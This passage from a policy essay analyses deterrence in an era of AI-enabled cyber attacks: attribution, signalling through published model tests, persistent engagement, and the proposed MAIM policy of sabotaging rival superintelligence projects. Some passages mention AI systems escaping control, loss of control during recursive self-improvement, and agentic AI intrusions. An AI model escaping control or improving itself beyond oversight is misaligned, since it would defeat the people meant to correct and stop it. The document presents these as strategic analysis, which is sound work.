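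The remaining approach is to make an attack less harmful by detecting outbreaks earlier, producing vaccines faster and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures help regardless of which model the attacker used, and they also help against natural epidemics. But they are expensive, and a government may cut them after a few years without a major outbreak. Some biodefence research also involves making or studying dangerous agents, which risks accidents and can look like a weapons programme to other governments. The convention permits such research for protective purposes, but Biopreparat's civilian cover gave governments a lasting reason to doubt one another's explanations.

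## Deterring an attack: retaliation, defence and proof of capability

A cyber attack seems to make a better threat than a disease, because the attacker can choose a target and doesn't put its own people's health at risk. In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security, called Anthropic's Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China needed its own version. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that he wanted a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability" like that of nuclear-armed states. On this view, two rivals are safer when both can attack with AI than when only one can. Whether that is true depends on what an attacker stands to gain and expects to lose.

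### When a threat outweighs a gain

In the simplest model, the threat of retaliation deters an attack if:

chance of attribution × chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > gain from the attack

The chance of retaliation here means the chance that the victim hits back once it knows who attacked. The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| | Crippling attack on a power grid | Routine espionage |
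| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of attribution | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of retaliation once attributed | 70% | 10% |
| Cost of retaliation to the attacker | 200 | 10 |
| Expected punishment | 112 | 0.5 |
| Attacker's gain | 60 | 5 |
| Does the threat deter? | Yes | No |

A government will be under great pressure to retaliate, perhaps with missiles, if an attack disables its power grid. If spies steal some of its files, it might only expel diplomats or charge hackers it will never arrest, partly because its own spies also steal files. Better attribution therefore does little to deter espionage, because the expected punishment would be mild even if the victim always identified the spy.

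Deterrence of the crippling attack could still fail. If attackers use AI to cut the chance of attribution to 40%, the expected punishment falls to 56, just below the gain. The threat is also weaker if a state expects to be punished whether or not it attacks. In Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), a mathematical model of cyber deterrence, the strength of the threat depends on how much attacking raises the chance of retaliation. If a state thinks it has a 30% chance of being hit even if it does nothing, attacking raises that chance only to 56%. The expected punishment then rises by 52, which is less than the gain, so the threat fails.

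The American record on espionage fits the second column. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the web domains of two hacking platforms run by a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) reports that the group worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. The group had been active since May 2018, and in September 2024 it got into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Losing two platforms was a small penalty for eight years of spying. *The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, 2026) finds that American attempts to deter Chinese cyber attacks have not changed China's behaviour.

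A partial exception came in 2013, when the Obama administration told Beijing that the theft of company secrets was putting the whole relationship at risk, and raised the matter at every level of government. American officials and the security company FireEye reported that China later cut such operations drastically (Healey and Snyder, 2026, *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*). The demand covered only one kind of spying, and China risked far more than a few indictments.

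### Attribution without a provider

The provider's records helped the targets of the 2025 Claude campaign, but victims of an attack run on a downloaded model get no such help. In early July 2026, attackers used a tool built from two open-source agent frameworks against Taiwan's government. According to Lee, the tool ran up to eight AI agents over four days, mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. It then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The Israeli security firm Dream, which analysed the attack, could not tell which model the agents had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit.

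Investigators can often identify an attacker without identifying its model, using evidence such as the servers it used, the targets it chose and reports from human spies. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 still linked some groups to the Chinese state after they had automated scouting and malware development with DeepSeek and other open models. The same groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks. Open models have probably made attribution harder, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The increase in attacks may hinder attribution as much as the disguise open models provide, because an agency that can investigate only a few hundred intrusions a year will leave a larger share unexplained.

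### Whether the victim would retaliate

Researchers rarely see deterrence succeed, because a state that abandons a planned attack doesn't announce it. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) tried to observe it using a wargame called Tantalus. Each player chose an action, saw any threats from other players, and could then change the action before it took effect. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyber attacks about as often as planned conventional ones.

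Threats *of* cyber attack changed fewer players' minds than nuclear threats did. Players also seldom tried to deter cyber attacks, apparently because they regarded them as inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments are neglecting a tool that works. That may be too optimistic, since players don't face the consequences of a war, but the results do suggest that deterrence against cyber attacks is weak partly because states rarely attempt it.

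Two other findings support this. American survey respondents were far less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, the American cyber strategy of 2026 describes the country's capabilities as unmatched but doesn't mention China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. A government reading the strategy would learn that the United States is strong, but not which acts would provoke it to retaliate.

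Iran's recent attacks show that states sometimes attack infrastructure despite the risk of retaliation. Segal and Ferren (2026) report in *Changing China’s Cyber Calculus* that attacks in July hit water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 American states, and that some utilities lost pressure. In August, The Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. These attacks fell well short of crippling a country, so Iran may have judged that they would not provoke a large response. Iran had also already faced American and Israeli efforts to destroy its nuclear facilities, and a state that is being punished anyway has less to lose by attacking.

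### Showing a weapon without losing it

A threat works only if the rival believes it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both. If any of the three is zero, there is no deterrence.

Proving that a cyber weapon works can make it less effective. A state can parade a missile and still fire it the next day, but if it demonstrates an attack on a rival's power grid, the rival can find the flaw and fix it. If the state keeps the weapon secret, it deters nobody. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call such weapons clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines very well and kept this secret. A spy ring eventually told the Soviet Union, which took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover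 some of its tracking ability.

Green and Long suggest that a state should conceal a capability that is unique and cheap to counter, and that it can reveal one that it could replace and that the rival would be slow to counter. They give an example of each from the 1980s:

- The United States allegedly had an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, for interfering with Soviet command systems. It kept quiet about the programme because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily.
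- After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence conversations. It had other ways to listen, and changing the radio procedures would have been expensive for a sluggish Soviet bureaucracy.

A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real, but fed them false details of the technology. As late as 1988, the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

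By these tests, a state should hide an individual software flaw, but its model's general ability to find flaws is much better to reveal. A rival can't defend against that ability with a single update, because the model can look for another flaw if one is fixed. Demonstrating an older cyber weapon, by contrast, could use it up.

### Published tests as signals

Governments and companies now routinely reveal this general ability by publishing test results. AISI's report that Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated corporate network showed Beijing what the model could do without disclosing a flaw in any Chinese system. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not allege that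 anyone had used either model against China.

The results are noisy, however, as Epoch AI showed for the early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. They are also easy to misread. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview failed a range that imitates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

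In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) model a defender that can hint at its ability to retaliate but cannot always identify attackers correctly. They find that vague signals can still deter attacks in some cases.

The larger gap is that a test score shows capability but not the will to retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses costly signals, which are credible because a bluffer would not want to bear the consequences of sending them. One type is tying one's hands, such as by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Publishing a high score doesn't bind anyone in this way. The company that publishes it has an interest in impressing customers and can't commit its government to retaliate.

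China's signals also vary in credibility. At the same conference, Zhou said that one of 360's tools had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, but The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* notes that it had not been independently tested. Open-weight models are more convincing because foreigners can test them on their own machines. British testers found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5, even though Moonshot had tried to reduce the model's hacking skills. Their finding demonstrated China's capability more credibly than 360 could have.

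### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Zhou argues that nuclear war never happened because both sides had the weapons and deterred each other. He had a commercial interest in making the comparison, since he was presenting his own company's products, but it also has serious supporters. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, thinks Mythos changes the logic of coercion as nuclear weapons did, while accepting that no software exploit has killed on anything like the same scale.

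Cold War leaders knew that a nuclear exchange would destroy their countries. Cyber attacks, however, have seldom done severe damage even in wartime, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes. Healey and Snyder say that cyber weapons have never been destructive enough to produce mutually assured destruction, but they think AI makes a cyber version slightly more plausible in the coming years because vulnerabilities and offensive skills are both increasing.

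Nuclear deterrence also depended on forces that could survive an attack and strike back. A model's weights can easily survive one, since a state can keep copies in many places. But the model's usefulness for immediate retaliation depends on flaws in the rival's networks and existing access to them, which the rival can remove with a software update or a thorough search. The Soviet Union could not disable American missiles by repairing its own equipment. The victim of a missile could also see where it came from. As an American deputy defence secretary put it in 2010, "a missile comes with a return address", but a computer virus generally doesn't.

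The greatest problem for Zhou's argument is that China and the United States already have nuclear weapons. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might use them in response to a cyber attack. That threat may be hard to believe for anything short of a catastrophe, but a strategic deterrent is meant to prevent catastrophic attacks. China's nuclear weapons would make an American president hesitate before blacking out Shanghai, even if China had no equivalent of Mythos.

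A new cyber weapon might weaken deterrence. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender always benefits from a retaliatory weapon more destructive than any it had before. A milder weapon can sometimes undermine deterrence, because an attacker who expects the defender to use it instead of a harsher one expects less damage from retaliation.

Zhou is more convincing when he warns of "one-sided transparency", in which American organisations can scan Chinese systems with Mythos while China can't see its own weaknesses. This gives China a good reason to want such a model, but mainly for defence.

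### Persistent engagement

Since 2018 the United States has relied less on threats in cyberspace and more on constant action. Under its doctrine of persistent engagement, US Cyber Command continually enters foreign networks, disrupts hostile hackers and tries to keep the initiative. The scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that networked states are always in contact, so waiting to punish an attack makes little sense. They think rivals will learn from repeated clashes which acts the other side tolerates, and that their competition will become more predictable.

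Healey and Snyder see no sign of this after eight years. Hostile activity has not obviously declined, and the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse. They grant that secret operations may have stopped particular attacks, and nobody can know how many more there would have been without them. But the theory predicted stability. It includes no date or measure by which to judge failure, and the only response it offers to continued attacks is to do more.

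Their deeper objection is that escalation depends on what each side wants. Rivals who seek gains within limits may settle into a pattern, but those who seek dominance will treat each move by the other side as a reason to escalate. A Pentagon official has said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Each side tends to regard its own intrusions as normal and the other's as treachery. The Cato Institute also criticises offensive strategies, arguing that cyber attacks don't deter further attacks, although it finds that they seldom provoke them.

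Krishnan adds that persistent engagement was designed for contests between states. American hackers can disrupt a Chinese military unit that they have studied for years, but not thousands of strangers who have each downloaded a capable model. AI could still help by letting a small staff disrupt more operations at once, though the rival can also use it to rebuild faster.

### Calm in peacetime, danger in a crisis

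States have so far reacted mildly to each other's cyber attacks. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, a paper from 2020, explains that leaders can use such attacks to release pressure, because they rarely kill anyone and their effects are often temporary. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and allowed a cyber attack on Iranian computers instead. Iran did not respond with violence.

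The paper warns that this pattern could reverse in a severe crisis. If leaders think war is coming anyway, they have reason to use their cyber weapons first, while surprise is still possible and the flaws they rely on can still be exploited. In the invented example above, the gain from crippling a power grid was 60. If war seemed imminent and the blackout would delay the enemy's army, the gain might rise to 150, above the expected punishment of 112. The attacker may also expect to be hit whatever it does, so less of that punishment would result from its own attack.

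Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, doubts that a surprise cyber attack would achieve much, because the victim would be angry and still have its armed forces. He is probably right in most cases. But a leader who wrongly believes that such an attack would be decisive can still start a war, and reports of what frontier models can do make that belief easier to hold. The long peacetime record of restraint is therefore weak evidence about how the two states would behave in a confrontation over Taiwan.

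### Making the attack fail

Deterrence by denial reduces the attacker's expected gain. In the earlier example of a crippling attack with a 40% chance of attribution, the threat of 56 no longer outweighed the gain of 60. If better defences lower the attacker's chance of success to 80%, the expected gain falls to 48 and the threat outweighs it again. This works because a failed attack also carries a risk of punishment. If the victim retaliated only after successful attacks, better defences would reduce the expected gain and the expected punishment in the same proportion.

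Deterring espionage requires much stronger defences. If a spy expects a punishment of 0.5 and would gain 5 from succeeding, the defender would have to stop more than 90% of attempts. Failed attempts also harm the spy in other ways, such as by exposing its tools, but AI is making those tools cheaper to replace.

In practice, deterrence by denial depends mostly on repairing software flaws faster. Krishnan wrote in April that fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found had been patched, but that was only nine days after Anthropic announced the model, too early to show much about how fast developers would eventually work. He also points out that nobody can halt a nuclear reactor whenever an update appears, and that one flaw in a shared library may affect dozens of programs whose maintainers all have to act. He cites aviation as a model, because American regulators can ground an entire fleet at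 once when they find an unsafe condition, without the usual months of consultation. Congress could give regulators similar power over critical software, although for two decades it has failed to make even the sharing of threat information mandatory.

Where repair is too slow, operators can limit the damage. An attacker gains less from breaking into a water company's computers if the company can run its pumps by hand. Ferren and colleagues also want technology companies to be legally liable for insecure products. They accept that China would still break in sometimes, and aim to stop one break-in from spreading to thousands of other organisations.

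A state that suddenly rushes to patch its systems during a crisis could push its rival to exploit the remaining flaws before they are fixed. Constant patching in peacetime is less dangerous because no single week looks like the rival's last chance to use them.

### Three or more capable states

Most theories of deterrence were developed for two superpowers. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that Cold War treaties can be rebuilt for a world with three nuclear "peers". Cyber conflict involves more potential attackers, and open-weight models keep increasing their number.

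Additional attackers add to the number of attacks and also encourage other states to attack, because suspicion of one state protects the others from retaliation. Suppose three states, A, B and C, are equally likely to be behind an attack that leaves no useful clues. The victim should assign each a 33% probability of being responsible. If A starts attacking three times as often, the probabilities for the next such attack become 60% for A and 20% each for B and C. B and C are now less likely to face retaliation, so they have more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues show that, in their model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before.

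States already disguise their cyberattacks as the work of other countries. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, because North Korea was an obvious suspect. Open models may make such disguises easier. If hackers from ten countries use the same Chinese model to write their code, the style of the code reveals less about who ordered an attack.

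Better attribution usually helps the victim, but it can backfire. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked, and that a certain kind of evidence makes it 80% sure that A is guilty. It retaliates every time it sees that evidence. Its analysts then develop a finer test, which makes them 95% sure in two-thirds of these cases and only 50% sure in the rest. The government holds back in the uncertain third, so when A attacks and leaves this kind of evidence, its chance of facing retaliation falls from 100% to about 79%. In Baliga and colleagues' model, it is safer to reduce false alarms, or to detect more attacks without making the culprits harder to tell apart.

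The model also suggests that a government should promise its toughest responses to the states it can most easily deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones. North Korea, for example, has few digital industries to lose, so a threat of cyber retaliation deters it less than it deters China. But if a government concentrates on China and Russia alone, others can attack more freely, and their attacks make it easier for China and Russia to hide their own.

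A growing number of attackers weakens deterrence by retaliation more than deterrence by denial. A state has to tailor its threats to each rival and know which one attacked, whereas a single patch stops all of them from exploiting the same flaw.

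## Deterring a rival's development by threatening sabotage

Patching protects a state against existing models, but it may not be enough against a far stronger model that a rival is still building. A government that fears such a model may want to stop the project before it succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed policy of deterring such projects by threatening to sabotage them. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper whose nonproliferation plan Toner criticised. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

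### How MAIM would work

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. Or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger its rivals too. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to see such a project as a threat to their survival either way, and to sabotage it.

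The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would start with espionage to learn how far the rival's project has got, then use covert operations to degrade a training run. Next would come open cyber attacks on data centres, then physical strikes on the data centres or the power plants that supply them. As a last resort, the state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to stop before physical strikes begin.

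Several further steps are supposed to keep this standoff stable. Governments would explain in advance which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would avoid hardening them against attack. They would learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Over time, agreed inspections would replace some of the spying.

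Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates two claims in the proposal. The first is a prediction that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's bid for superintelligence, and that this will hold development back. The second is a recommendation that governments strengthen this arrangement because the alternatives are worse. Someone could accept the prediction without accepting the recommendation.

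Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is already the default. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so the means exist. But there seems to be no public case of one state sabotaging another's frontier AI project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume that they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The absence of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that deterrence is working.

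Delaney also estimates the probability of the prediction, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected this, would respond with attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this would happen.

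The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That needn't mean war, because the United States might continue development in better-protected data centres. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they illustrate how modest doubts about each step add up, and that MAIM could fail before or after sabotage begins.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

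MAIM's name echoes the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, but the resemblance is limited.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What sets off the response | An attack | A project that may lead to dominance |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| What a state has to detect | Incoming missiles | Progress inside a rival's laboratories |
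| What keeps the peace | Neither side can disarm the other | Each side can disable the other's project |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable, such as a clear red line, visible attacks and weapons that survive a first strike. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation and so doesn't need forces that survive an attack. They instead compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

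The comparison with Iran clarifies the proposal but makes it less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Mazarr objects that MAIM would make striking first an accepted part of the system, whereas peace during the Cold War rested on each side's inability to strike first successfully.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows mathematically why waiting was easier with nuclear weapons. In its model, a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is larger than:

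(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of striking. With invented values of 50% for *π*, 1,000 for *D* and 10 for *I*, the prize would have to exceed 1,020. If *π* were only 10%, the prize would have to exceed 9,100.

The formula assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting. The paper argues that waiting is dangerous in a race to build AI that outperforms people, because the winner will either dominate the loser or lose control of its AI and ruin both. If waiting carried an expected loss of 500, the prize needed at a 50% chance of success would fall from 1,020 to 20. Fear of losing can therefore make both racing and sabotage look reasonable, even when they are very risky. But the model assumes that the winner dominates completely. If the loser could still defend itself,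 waiting would be less dangerous and the pressure to act first would ease.

### Why a state might race anyway

A threat deters only if the target is better off giving in. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) meets this condition. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or continues and suffers sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

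Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would target especially dangerous methods, mainly intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. A state that avoided recursion could keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would have something to lose by pursuing it. This is a good answer if the threatening state can distinguish recursion from ordinary projects and keeps its promise not to attack the ordinary ones. Otherwise, the target faces the same situation that Rehman and colleagues describe.

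A related objection is that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, because at least one side can always do better by changing its own behaviour. Superintelligence might be so valuable that a state would try for it even if sabotage were very likely. Suppose a state gains 1,000 if it succeeds and loses 10 if its attempt is sabotaged. Trying is then worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage exceeds about 99%. If success is worth only 30, any chance above 75% is enough to deter the state. A state that thought the prize was unlimited would try unless sabotage were certain.

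So the objection holds if the prize is boundless, but not for every finite prize. The risk of losing control of the AI also lowers the expected value of trying to build it. If leaders thought an undisturbed project was equally likely to end in a success worth 1,000 or a disaster worth −1,000, they would have no reason to try even without a threat. MAIM's stability therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about superintelligence, which a rival can influence only slightly.

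Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. The racer would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it kept racing despite warnings and limited sabotage, other governments would have better evidence of its intentions and could then justify stronger measures, though deterrence would have failed by that point.

### When the rival is only months behind

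Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to seven months on hacking tests, which seems to weaken the case for MAIM, because neither state can dominate if neither gets far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney made this argument in April 2025, when they put China about six months behind. A follower might also steal the leader's weights. In the article's comments, a defender of MAIM said such theft was arguably a form of sabotage, because it reduces the leader's advantage.

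Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could become a large one during a recursion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the earlier pace, a five-month lead would equal 50 months of ordinary progress. The follower could start its own recursion five months later, but by then the leader might have used its lead to slow the follower down.

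Compute could widen the gap further. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, so it could use about seven times as many copies of the same model to automate research. A Chinese laboratory that stole American weights would still have fewer copies working on the next model.

Mazarr thinks this scenario is too abrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products. Delaney shares Fearon's doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power, and adds that governments can isolate their command systems from outside networks.

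No one can test these forecasts in advance. The current lag is reassuring about the present balance, but it doesn't show how large the gap would become if research suddenly sped up. China may also fail to notice the danger. Delaney reports that influential people there are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. China would have little reason to threaten sabotage if it didn't believe they would.

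### Seeing a dangerous project

To sabotage the right project at the right time, a state has to know what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, questions whether it can. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no comparable physical trace. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because its developers had achieved so much with comparatively little hardware.

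Arnold raises three other problems. A breakthrough could come too quickly for intelligence agencies to understand it. Many laboratories, some spread over several sites, are harder to watch than one national project. And spies who track a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so the rival can't tell whether they want to keep the balance or upset it.

An intelligence agency may miss a real bid for dominance, or it may mistake an ordinary cloud provider's large chip purchase for one. Suppose analysts watch 20 foreign projects, only one of which is dangerous. They recognise the dangerous one 90% of the time and wrongly flag each harmless one 10% of the time. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false. If each state also fears that the other will act on a false alarm, each has a reason to attack first.

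Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war, but say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM, and that MAIM's talks and inspections would reduce that danger. They say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, while one critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks.

The first part of this answer is only half convincing. States would be nervous about each other's projects even without MAIM. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects, and has prepared the means to do it, will find it harder to wait for better evidence after an alarming report. The inspections would help, but they aren't in place yet.

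China may also see more of American AI development than the United States sees of China's. Arnold thinks Chinese spies have an easier task than American ones, because American laboratories have poor security and China's government watches its own firms and people closely. The United States can learn a great deal from Chinese open-weight releases about finished models, but not about unreleased ones.

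### Where the red line falls

Fully automated AI research is a less clear red line than it sounds, because a state can approach it gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. If AI systems did 60% of a laboratory's research one year, 75% the next and 85% the year after, no single increase would seem worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a feedback loop, in which AI systems help build better ones, may already have begun, since coding agents now do crucial work in AI engineering.

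Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft, which fly more cautiously near NATO territory because Russia doesn't know exactly what would get them shot down.

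In these examples, however, both sides can usually see what has happened, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. A change in how much research a company's AI does on its own isn't obvious. Iran's attacks on American water utilities also suggest that states will test how far they can go without crossing an unclear red line.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the first acts of sabotage can make a red line clear if talks fail to do so. This is in tension with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project and make future attempts look less promising. But American officials could learn where China's red line is only if they knew that China was responsible and which activity it objected to. Otherwise, they might mistake a sabotaged training run for an engineering fault. A state that wants its sabotage to communicate a red line therefore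 has to give up some secrecy and accept a greater risk of retaliation.

### Whether sabotage would buy enough time

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects are easy to disrupt. These projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily move them underground. Many laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

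Critics think the damage would be harder to do and quicker to repair. Mazarr writes that neither state could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A developer could also rebuild a data centre or move its training run elsewhere. Cutting off electricity might not work quickly either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) report in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. They were studying how American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped control, but a foreign saboteur would face the same backup power.

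If a rival's most dangerous project were in one data centre, a saboteur would have to disable only that one, but it would have to know which one it was. If the project were equally likely to be at any of 20 sites and the saboteur could disable only five, it would have a 25% chance of hitting the right one. If the developer had spread the work over ten sites and needed only seven to continue, the saboteur would have to disable at least four at about the same time. Dispersal makes training less efficient, but a government that expects sabotage may accept that.

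The delay also has to be long enough. But if a project is five months ahead and sabotage sets it back six, the saboteur is one month ahead, and the victim has the same reason to attack that the saboteur had. For the sabotage to restore a balance, the saboteur has to hold back its own project as well. Delaney thinks China might agree to this, because a government worried enough about superintelligence to attack another country's project would probably accept limits on its own project.

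*Against racing to AGI* argues that threats of sabotage can deter development only temporarily. Researchers can improve algorithms and chips without a giant data centre, and would keep doing so while the largest projects were on hold. If the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Spies would then have far more possible sites to watch.

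Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They want MAIM to prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. The disagreement is about what happens after those years. If the inspections are ready in time, the delay could be very valuable. If they aren't, the threat of sabotage will become less reliable just as dangerous projects become easier to hide.

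The milder forms of sabotage may stop working first. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a well-funded project could use AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws. Stronger physical security could also keep out saboteurs. A rival that could no longer sabotage the project covertly would have only missiles left, and could not take smaller steps first to show that it was serious.

### Whether the target would back down

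An attack on data centres could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American statement of 2018 that a damaging cyber attack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders could decide that American dominance is a smaller risk than nuclear war, and so refrain from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same ambiguous threat as evidence that deterrence can work without precise red lines. If the threat does deter attacks, it should also discourage China from sabotaging American AI projects.

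A missile strike would be harder still to justify. Most governments currently see training a model as a normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials understand superintelligence better. They regard an attempt at total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Norms can change, but the target would also have to accept this view just after foreign missiles had hit its territory.

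Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that seems harmless. They think war becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly, and note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. *Demonstrating Restraint* likewise suggests that a government might risk nuclear escalation if it thought a rival's AI threatened its country's survival. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when the danger is obvious, which may be very late.

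Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage over China, which makes a negotiated slowdown attractive. But a president might not want to look weak by giving in to sabotage, and American leaders might dismiss China's warnings because China has issued many "final warnings" with little effect. Small acts of sabotage could make the next warning more believable, but could also anger the people who have to decide whether to compromise. A conflict over Taiwan would make things worse, because attacks on data centres would look less extreme once the two countries were already fighting.

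Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, but Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argues for MAIM, notes that Vladimir Putin has little chance of obtaining superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. China could offer to slow its own development in exchange for American restraint, but Russia has much less to offer, so a deal between the United States and China might leave it as frightened as before.

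### Protecting data centres or leaving them exposed

MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's AI projects, so its supporters don't want governments to harden their projects against attack. They fear that secret, heavily protected projects would cause panic. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to disperse, conceal and protect its AI infrastructure, and wants both countries to formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Under his proposal, better intelligence and continued investment would reassure each side that it wasn't falling far behind.

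In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making the AI industry more resilient. They propose developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons rather than trying to limit the pace of progress. The aim is to avoid disaster during the transition, whatever course it takes.

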